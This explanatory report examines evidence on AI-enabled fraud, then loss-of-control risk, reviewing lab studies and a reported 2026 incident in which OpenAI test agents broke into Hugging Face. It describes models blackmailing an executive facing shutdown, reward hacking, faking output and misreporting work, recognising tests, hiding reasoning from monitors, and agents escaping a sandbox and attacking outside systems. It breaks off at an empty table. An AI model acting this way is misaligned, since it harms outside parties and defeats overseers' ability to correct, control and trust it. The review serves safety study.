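The FBI applies the label "AI Related" to any complaint whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", without requiring proof that the criminal used AI. A victim may wrongly guess that a voice was cloned. A complaint about a fake "AI trading robot" would also count, even if the fraudster used no AI. The FBI does not say how many of the investment complaints are of this kind, and investment fraud accounts for most of the losses.

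A larger problem is that criminals would have committed many of these frauds anyway. Total losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Reported losses then took three more years to double again, so in percentage terms they grew faster before criminals had chatbots than afterwards. AI may still have made a difference, since the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may have driven the earlier rise, and growth might have slowed further without AI. But the rising total alone doesn't show how much AI contributed.

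Figures from Australia support the same conclusion. Reported scam losses there fell by roughly a quarter from 2023 to 2024, to about 2 billion Australian dollars, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre, a government body. AI tools were becoming better and cheaper over the same period. AI may still have helped criminals, since Australia was also making a serious effort against scams at the time, but the fall shows that other influences on fraud can outweigh whatever AI adds.

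The FBI's figures may understate AI's role in fraud, because they may miss most of the cases that involved AI, but they may also overstate it, because AI may have made little difference to many of the cases counted. Bengio and colleagues describe systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime as limited, and the FBI's new category does little to change that.

### Where "4.5 times more profitable" comes from

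INTERPOL gave no source or method when it announced this figure, which probably comes from Chainalysis data that were public two months earlier. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, Burns Koven (2026) told a US Senate committee on behalf of Chainalysis that scams with visible payments to AI vendors took in "4.5 times more revenue per scam" than those without. The figures match closely enough that coincidence is unlikely, but this does not confirm the link. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* attributes INTERPOL's claim only to what "investigators believe".

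The difference between revenue and profit matters when measuring harm, because a gang that replaces paid workers with AI can make a larger profit without taking more money from its victims.

Chainalysis can see cryptocurrency payments because blockchains, the shared ledgers behind most cryptocurrencies, are public. It looked for scams that had paid Chinese-language vendors, many of them on Telegram, for face-swapping software, deepfake tools or language models. As Burns Koven acknowledges, many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, so a gang that pays for ChatGPT with a credit card is counted among those with no visible link to the vendors. Her figures therefore compare gangs that made traceable purchases from certain vendors with all other gangs, including others that use AI.

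That flaw could make AI look less useful to criminals than it is. A probably more serious problem is that large gangs tend to buy more tools, which could make AI look more useful than it is. Suppose there are 100 gangs and AI has no effect on their takings. Ten are large and take in $5 million each, and the other 90 are small and take in $500,000 each. Eight of the large gangs and eight of the small ones buy AI tools. The 16 buyers then average $2.75 million, about 4.5 times the average of roughly $607,000 for the other 84.

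Chainalysis's results for other tools suggest that something like this is happening. Scams that used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of fake websites and messages, were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams. For scams that bought social media accounts in bulk, the figure was 238. Buying accounts is very unlikely to multiply a gang's income that much. It is more likely that professional gangs buy accounts in bulk and amateurs don't. If so, the same difference between gangs could explain the 4.5 figure for AI.

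The same data also offer some evidence that AI helps scammers. The scams linked to AI vendors received an average of 35.1 payments a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, and their median daily revenue was also about nine times higher. Burns Koven infers that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once. Chatbots that handle the early conversations at low cost would probably produce this pattern, but so would nine times as many workers, and the comparison does not adjust for staff numbers. Chainalysis also sells the tracing tools that it recommends to governments, but it has published enough detail for readers to see these problems, which INTERPOL did not do in its announcement.

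### The 442-billion-dollar estimate

An even larger figure, $442 billion in global fraud losses in 2025, often appears beside claims about AI and fraud. According to Help Net Security, INTERPOL's threat assessment cites it as "one estimate", after warning that under-reporting makes the cost difficult to estimate. INTERPOL later named the source as the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), an international anti-fraud association.

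The $442 billion estimate covers scams of every kind and does not count those that used AI separately. GASA's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) draws on a survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets and found that shopping scams were the most common type. Feedzai's *5 Key Takeaways from the GASA Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) describes the $442 billion as losses by consumers in those 42 countries. By that description, the figure excludes consumer losses in other countries and all company losses to fraud. Feedzai, which published the survey jointly with GASA, sells fraud-prevention software.

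For the previous edition, GASA's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai Unveil 2024 Global State of Scams Report* (2024) put a year's worldwide losses at $1.03 trillion, based on 58,329 respondents. The newer estimate is less than half that, more likely because the countries, questions or calculations changed than because losses fell that far in a year. Either way, GASA's own series doesn't support the headline claim that global losses "climb" to $442 billion.

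Survey estimates of how many people are scammed can vary widely with the definition alone. Almost a quarter of adults in GASA's survey said that scammers had taken money from them in the past year, while Gallup counted 6% of American adults as victims. The surveys covered different countries, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that they did not measure quite the same thing. Someone who received a worthless pair of shoes, for example, might count as a victim in only one of them.

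Estimates from traced payments are also hard to reconcile. Burns Koven put cryptocurrency scams worldwide at $17 billion for 2025, of which Chainalysis had identified at least $14 billion. Losses in complaints to the FBI involving cryptocurrency came to $11.4 billion. The FBI counts any crime report that mentions cryptocurrency, not only scams. But its complainants are mostly American and most victims don't complain, so the worldwide figure is probably too low.

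### What would identify the added harm

A rough estimate of the harm added by AI would need only the total loss in cases where criminals used AI, *L*, and the factor by which AI increased that loss, *m*. Without AI, the victims would have lost *L*/*m*, so the added harm is *L* × (1 − 1/*m*). If *m* is 2, for example, half of the loss would not have happened without AI.

The next table applies this to two possible totals from the FBI's report: the $893 million in complaints that mention AI, and the $7.2 billion lost to cryptocurrency investment fraud, assuming that every such gang used AI. None of the three factors is an established estimate. The first corresponds to the 20% excess that remained in the FBI's data after allowing for the type of crime, and the last assumes that AI caused all of the difference shown by Chainalysis's ratio.

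| Factor by which AI increases takings | Added harm if AI-related losses are $893m | Added harm if AI-related losses are $7.2bn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $149m | $1.2bn |
| 2 | $447m | $3.6bn |
| 4.5 | $695m | $5.6bn |

The highest result is almost 40 times the lowest, and the true figure could fall outside this range. The added harm could be close to zero if AI mostly replaces labour that the gangs already had, or it could exceed $5.6 billion once unreported losses are included. The figures also cover only American complaints and leave out non-financial harm.

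Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, so better evidence on the total would have to come from the criminals' side. AI developers know which accounts they have banned for fraud, and the FBI holds the phone numbers, web addresses and cryptocurrency wallets that victims report. Matching these records for a random sample of complaints would give a minimum estimate of the share of cases in which criminals used a commercial model. Records that police seize from scam compounds could cover some of the rest, including cases that involved open-weight models.

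It is hard to measure how much AI increases a gang's takings. Chainalysis can often date a gang's first payment to an AI vendor, so it could begin by comparing the gang's takings before and after that date. Suppose they rise from $100,000 to $150,000 a month, while the takings of similar gangs that have not yet bought AI rise from $100,000 to $130,000. The purchase would then account for at most $20,000 of the rise, and possibly less, because a gang may buy AI while it is expanding for other reasons, such as hiring more workers.

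Interruptions that the gangs did not choose would be more convincing evidence of AI's effect. When a developer bans a network's accounts or a popular chatbot goes down for a day, scammers lose the tool suddenly while everything else stays much the same. Chainalysis used similar reasoning to look at who carries out scams that build trust before proposing a fake investment. After removing long-term and seasonal trends, it found that payments to these scams drop during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, which suggests that people in East and Southeast Asia do much of the work. A similar drop during a chatbot outage would suggest that AI was doing some of it. A short outage might not reveal the effect, though, because a victim who has been chatting for six weeks may pay on schedule even if the chatbot is down that day.

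Even a good estimate for individual gangs would not establish the national total, because a gang that uses AI may take savings that another gang would have stolen a month later. To detect this, researchers would need repeated surveys of the whole population that use the same questions and method of calculation from year to year and measure losses to all fraud as well as to fraud with AI.

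## Why might an AI system escape human control, and what have laboratory tests shown?

Nobody has recorded a lasting case of an AI system escaping human control, so estimates of this risk can't start from known cases, as estimates of fraud losses start from people who know they have lost money. The argument for worrying about loss of control rests on how developers train AI systems, and it is older than today's models. Most tests of whether models behave as the argument predicts date from 2025 or later.

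### How training could lead a system to resist control

Developers can't write down everything they want from an AI system, so they train it to do well on something they can measure. Suppose a company wants satisfied customers, so it rewards a customer service agent for every complaint the agent marks as resolved. An agent that closed complaints without reading them would get an excellent score. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard argument step by step, borrowing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

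Experiments have produced small versions of this problem. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which people's feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing them that it was right, but did not make its answers more accurate.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without doing the job, and a more capable system can find more ways to do this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of computer-hacking ability. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a good reward. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

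An agent that cheats is a nuisance, but its developer can retrain it or switch it off. The concern about control is that an agent might resist this. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. For example, an agent whose job is to keep a website online will usually benefit from more passwords and more computers, and it will fail if someone switches it off. It could resist without fearing death or loving power, as long as it plans well enough to work out that a shutdown would end the task and has learned nothing that outweighs this.

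Testing may not reveal such a tendency, because a system that can tell a test from real use may behave well in the test and differently afterwards. This can happen without any plan to deceive. If developers reward good behaviour only in situations that look like tests, the system may learn to behave well only in those situations.

Swoboda and colleagues include one more step, rapid self-improvement. I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could do so repeatedly and soon far surpass people. Without this step, or something like it, the argument doesn't show that people could never regain control. A less capable system might resist shutdown and do damage, but people would have many more chances to stop it.

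Some critics reject the argument outright. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The usual reply is that a system can understand what people value without acting on it, as a competent fraudster does.

A more serious difficulty is that the instrumental convergence thesis describes a system that pursues a goal single-mindedly. Developers train current models on a wide variety of tasks, and also train them to stop when told to. A tendency that would be useful to a perfect planner may never develop in such a model, or may be too weak to matter. Theory can't settle this, which is why the tests are important.

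### What a loss of control would require

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for an AI system to escape human control. It must have abilities that could undermine that control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot with no access to cloud computers can't copy itself onto them, whatever its tendencies.

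The tendency is the least established of these conditions. Developers already give agents access to code, email and the internet, so at least some opportunities exist. Testers can measure ability fairly directly by giving a model a task and seeing whether it succeeds. To measure a tendency, they have to see what the model does when nobody has asked for the harmful act, and the result depends heavily on how they set up the situation. They must then judge whether the model would do the same outside the test. Bengio and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to say whether the capabilities and tendencies of today's systems would grow into a threat to human control.

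They judged in February 2026 that "Current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks". They made this judgement before the incidents of that summer and based it largely on abilities the systems lacked. Agents at the time reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Loss of control would also require a system to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world. Models had shown rudimentary forms of some of these abilities in laboratories, but typically they failed in basic ways or testers caught them.

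### Are the necessary abilities there?

An AI system that people could not switch off would have to run somewhere they could not reach, and the most obvious way to do that is to copy itself to other computers. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-replication into parts such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's files and staying in operation. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task, and in 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. Bengio and colleagues note that models did well at obtaining computing power but could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. In a separate laboratory study, a model had the chance to copy files that the researchers had presented as its own, and it copied them to a new server.

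AISI later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. These rates are averages across parts of the task, not the chance that a model could copy itself across the internet. If that took five independent steps and the model managed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all five in only about 8% of attempts. The 8% is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a model can try again, but the average can be high even if the model almost never manages one of the steps. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI said in December 2025 that it had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and that none of the models had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

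A year later, some AI agents had largely overcome the weakness at longer tasks that Bengio and colleagues described. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built to be hard to break into, with no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrator access to the research section in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra tested ideas and built its own tools as it worked. Its median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

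The test was easier than a real break-in would be. The network had automated protection but no security staff, the testers had switched off one of the Windows defences for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI had also asked the models to break in, so the test can't show whether they would do it unasked.

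The February judgement may still be correct about a lasting loss of control, since nobody has shown a system combining all the necessary abilities outside a laboratory. But the limits of what agents can do now support that judgement less, so it depends more on how agents tend to behave.

### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known experiment on tendencies is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In the main scenario, a model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody had told the model to threaten anyone. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some of the other models did so far less often.

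The researchers then changed the scenario to find out what caused the behaviour. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even if the company's aims did not conflict with their assigned goal. Without a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals, the models rarely or never did it. Instructions against such behaviour reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. These comparisons are more informative than the 96% figure because they suggest that the models were responding to the situation, not producing threats at random.

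The scenario can be criticised as contrived, because the model learned of the shutdown and the affair almost together and had few other ways to prevent the shutdown. Anthropic acknowledged that placing so many important facts side by side may have made blackmail unusually prominent. It also said that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. A blackmail rate of 96% in this scenario therefore can't be used to estimate how often an AI office assistant would blackmail someone.

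Anthropic said in its defence that it had built the scenario to find failures before they happen in real use. It also had some evidence that the models weren't just playing along with an obvious fiction. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. One would expect the opposite if the model misbehaved only in scenarios it took to be fictional. But the comparison doesn't show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail, because a model that is about to refuse may be more likely to write that the situation looks like a test, as part of its reason for refusing.

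### Anecdotes and human motives

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, criticises this kind of research more broadly. It compares studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In one case, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She might have invented a word for swan or signed two things in front of her. Summerfield and colleagues think that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into their subjects and lacked a clear theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

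Some of the examples are open to this objection. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI that failed to reply to another player in a game and then falsely claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. It may only have been imitating an excuse common in the text it learned from. In another study they cite, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it, but the researchers had told them to achieve their goal "at all costs". That wording almost encouraged the models to break rules, though not to lie about it afterwards.

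The same doubt applies to the blackmail study. Models learn from many stories in which a threatened machine turns on its owners, and a scenario in which an AI faces shutdown and has access to a compromising secret resembles the start of such a story. The model may have continued a familiar plot without having any general tendency to preserve itself.

Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities only by what a system does and the effects of its actions, without assuming that it is conscious or has experiences. On this view, a blackmail email would hurt the executive just as much whether the model was preserving itself or imitating a thriller. This approach works well for assessing harm, but predicting when the behaviour will occur requires knowing its cause. Behaviour that comes from imitating stories should mostly disappear when the situation stops resembling one, whereas a general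 tendency to remove obstacles should also appear in dull technical work. Testing models on such work many times, with proper comparisons, would help distinguish the two explanations, and later studies have moved in that direction.

### When models recognise the test

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers looked for covert actions, in which a model hides or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting, then tested them in 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

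However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that covert behaviour fell when they made a model more aware of the test and rose when they made it less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

Bengio and colleagues reproduce two examples of o3's reasoning from this research. In one test, the model had to answer questions about dangerous subjects after learning that a high score might lead developers to remove some of its abilities. In another, it received unrealistic tasks to see whether it would mark them complete without doing them. Both times, o3 correctly wrote that the task might be a test, though an intelligent person might well have suspected the same. More realistic tests would help, but a test must usually contain some temptation to misbehave, and a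 capable model may learn to recognize that temptation as a sign of a test.

### GPT-6 Astra passes some tests and fails another

The later research covers far more runs and far less dramatic situations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evidence is the release test results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some of which came from outside testers. Later that month, AISI published its own results from a simulated hacking exercise, which suggested the opposite.

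| Tester and test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: refused command | Retrying a command that a safety check had refused, or bypassing the check | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: warnings at work | Looking for another way past a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: planted target | Attacking a system outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: message board | Following improper instructions that testers had left there | 52% | 0% |
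| OpenAI: replayed coding work | An action that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo Research: data labels | Falsifying labels in a research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI: hacking exercise | Completing an unrequested attack through outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's replay of real coding work is the best answer to the complaint that test scenarios are contrived. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last part of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, this time with simulated tools. A monitoring system flagged 34 serious problems for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, the task was to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model used a secret access token to read messages without permission. Another model judged the cases, so the exact counts may be unreliable. But they come from ordinary work,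 and they suggest that serious overstepping is rare but still happens.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulation in which AISI gave each model a difficult hacking exercise. Earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models produced all the responses from the supposed internet, so nothing real was at risk. Nobody asked the models to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, but Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, although AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. Astra also used fake identities to deceive simulated developers, again without being asked.

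Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

### How much does the 29.2% show?

The rate depends strongly on the instructions. In earlier AISI results, which OpenAI included in its system card, there were 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and 2 in 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The gap between 12% and 29.2% probably comes from differences in the scenarios or in how AISI counted attacks, and it is a reason not to treat either number as a fixed property of the model. The two attacks under the more explicit instructions are in some ways more worrying than the other 60, because unclear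 instructions don't explain them.

AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. After a separate AISI test with live internet access, in which agents attacked real targets, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the combination of internet access and disabled filters made the outcome "entirely unsurprising". His point could also apply to the simulation. According to Help Net Security, AISI acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. But testers have to remove such safeguards to find out what a model tends to do, and OpenAI ran several of its own alignment tests without them for this reason. AISI also warned that barriers may become less reliable as models get better at escaping from isolated test environments. The 29.2% is therefore evidence about the model, but a poor guide to what customers of the finished product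 would experience.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often wrote that its environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be fake. But AISI responds in the system card that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted outside their scope. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can therefore do real damage.

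Astra may also have done worse partly because it is more capable. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, so a weaker model that started an attack and gave up would count as a success for alignment. This may partly explain GPT-5.5's figure of zero. It can't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often in general. But the rate of completed attacks could rise without models becoming more inclined to attack. Whatever the cause, a higher rate would mean more danger to outsiders.

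The difference between OpenAI's and AISI's results is harder to explain. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training. It built its planted-target test after the Hugging Face break-in, and says it did not create training exercises to match the test. Astra may have learned to leave such targets alone without learning a general rule that also covers outside software. If so, both sets of results are accurate, and a model can improve on every failure its developer has thought of and still be unreliable in situations nobody anticipated.

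### Good scores can mislead too

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that laboratory tests may make a model look safer than it is. It finds no convincing evidence that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and cannot rule out that Astra behaves well only because it recognises the tests. Most criticism of laboratory tests is instead that they make models look more dangerous than they are.

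Apollo Research's results give this complaint some support. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some cases Astra repeated the false claims when a person asked follow-up questions. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm false data would cause. But at the highest reasoning setting, it wrote in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo, which had only three days for its work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

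OpenAI tried to correct for this in the replayed coding work. When it excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This correction would miss any case in which a model suspected a test but did not write that down. OpenAI also found that when the models misbehaved, Astra's written reasoning contained fewer signs of it than its predecessor's. The flags came from a monitor that judged this reasoning, so Astra may have had fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges this loss of visibility but considers the overall results good enough to justify release.

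The complaint goes too far if every good score is taken as a sign that the model is hiding something, because then no test could count in the model's favour. It would be fairer to give good scores more weight when the model has little reason to suspect a test, and to check them against its behaviour in real use.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but cancelled the release after internal tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for accurately telling users about the work it had done.

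People who supervise an agent depend on it to stay within its limits and report truthfully. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a misleading account of its work therefore weakens their control, even if it isn't trying to escape and nothing worse happens. Cancelling a product is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is evidence that it found the results worrying. That evidence is modest, because OpenAI set the standard, Jain's remark doesn't reveal how far below it the model fell, and the company was already under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in.

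OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's statement that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Accurate reporting was one of GPT-6.1's weaknesses, so GPT-6.2 may have improved on GPT-6.1 without matching GPT-6, or OpenAI may have cared more about the problems with scope.

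GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). thezvi goes further and takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone don't prove that, but the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognises the test more often.

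## What have AI agents done without permission on real systems?

In 2026, AI agents got into computers belonging to companies and public bodies that had nothing to do with the agents' work. These cases involved real targets, which the laboratory evidence lacks. But almost all the known cases happened while developers were training or testing the agents, often with safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often a customer's assistant would do the same.

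### What OpenAI was testing in July

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a routine OpenAI test using ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden how capable the models were. The agents also ran without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. The main protection left was a sandbox with no direct route to the internet. Agents could still install software from an internal package store that they all shared.

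About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

Agents had been misusing the package store for two months. On 8 May an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through the store to get them. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and other agents soon began finding and leaving such notes. By 26 May agents had used the store to get onto the internet, and on 26 June they took administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

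On 4 July the agents' traffic made the store unavailable. OpenAI fixed the security hole it had found, installed a clean copy and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for security incidents had not yet realized that the agents were communicating with one another. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when the notes and the internet access were available, so the model may have learned that looking for other agents is useful.

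### From a message board to a break-in

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. Two work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to tasks that no agent could have completed. ExploitGym's creators did not plan this, but they estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw.

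Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that the package store recorded what other agents were fetching, and on 8 July one of them used a folder name to ask for help. Others replied the same way. Within hours, the agents on this improvised message board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

The agents did not simply submit the flag they had calculated, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI ran no such check. Any of these agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flag, so they did not need to fool the scorer, even to cheat.

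The agents organised themselves. One with a large budget of computing time sent out hundreds of assignments. Some took part in experiments likely to ruin their own scores so that the others could learn how the scoring worked.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials that users had left exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return internal files, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By the afternoon, they were running their own commands on the servers.

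About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

OpenAI says that by the end, the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live system. They had also gained administrator-level access to one cluster of its machines, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its internal network and staff messaging system. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

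The agents could have done much more damage to Hugging Face's users with the access they had. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that people download. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

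### How the companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses AI to sort through security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intruders. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the request because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model instead.

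Most of the attacking agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only because agents were by then breaking into its research systems too. An alert on 19 July led staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. The two companies compared information the next day, and some of these credentials matched those that Hugging Face's attacker had taken. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

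Agents gained full control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research environment. In one of the runs, a different internal model used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

### What METR concluded about the agents' aim

Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think it more likely that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer so that they could fool it. They had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' work in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or other agents' work for about 30. On either account the agents were reward hacking, since they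 were trying to get a passing mark for work they had not done, but in this case an outside company bore some of the consequences.

In reasoning that Wijk and colleagues later read, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

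A few agents held back. One stayed out of the attack because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person. But no agent tried to alert a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts Wijk and colleagues found only between three and six that considered it.

Agents also interfered with the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts contain output that an agent had faked. The known examples were small trials. In their written reasoning, the agents treated this as a way to fool the automated scorer and wrote very little about hiding from people. There were exceptions at Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious changes harmless-looking labels such as "diagnostics".

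The counts of agents and messages in this account are probably close to right, but the findings about motive are less certain. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries obscured the fact that an agent had plainly deceived Hugging Face. OpenAI also set the dates for the inquiry, agreed its questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the result. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

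### The other known cases

The remaining cases are smaller or less well documented. The table lists those for which at least some details are public.

| When | Developer | Setting | Who was affected | Known damage | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
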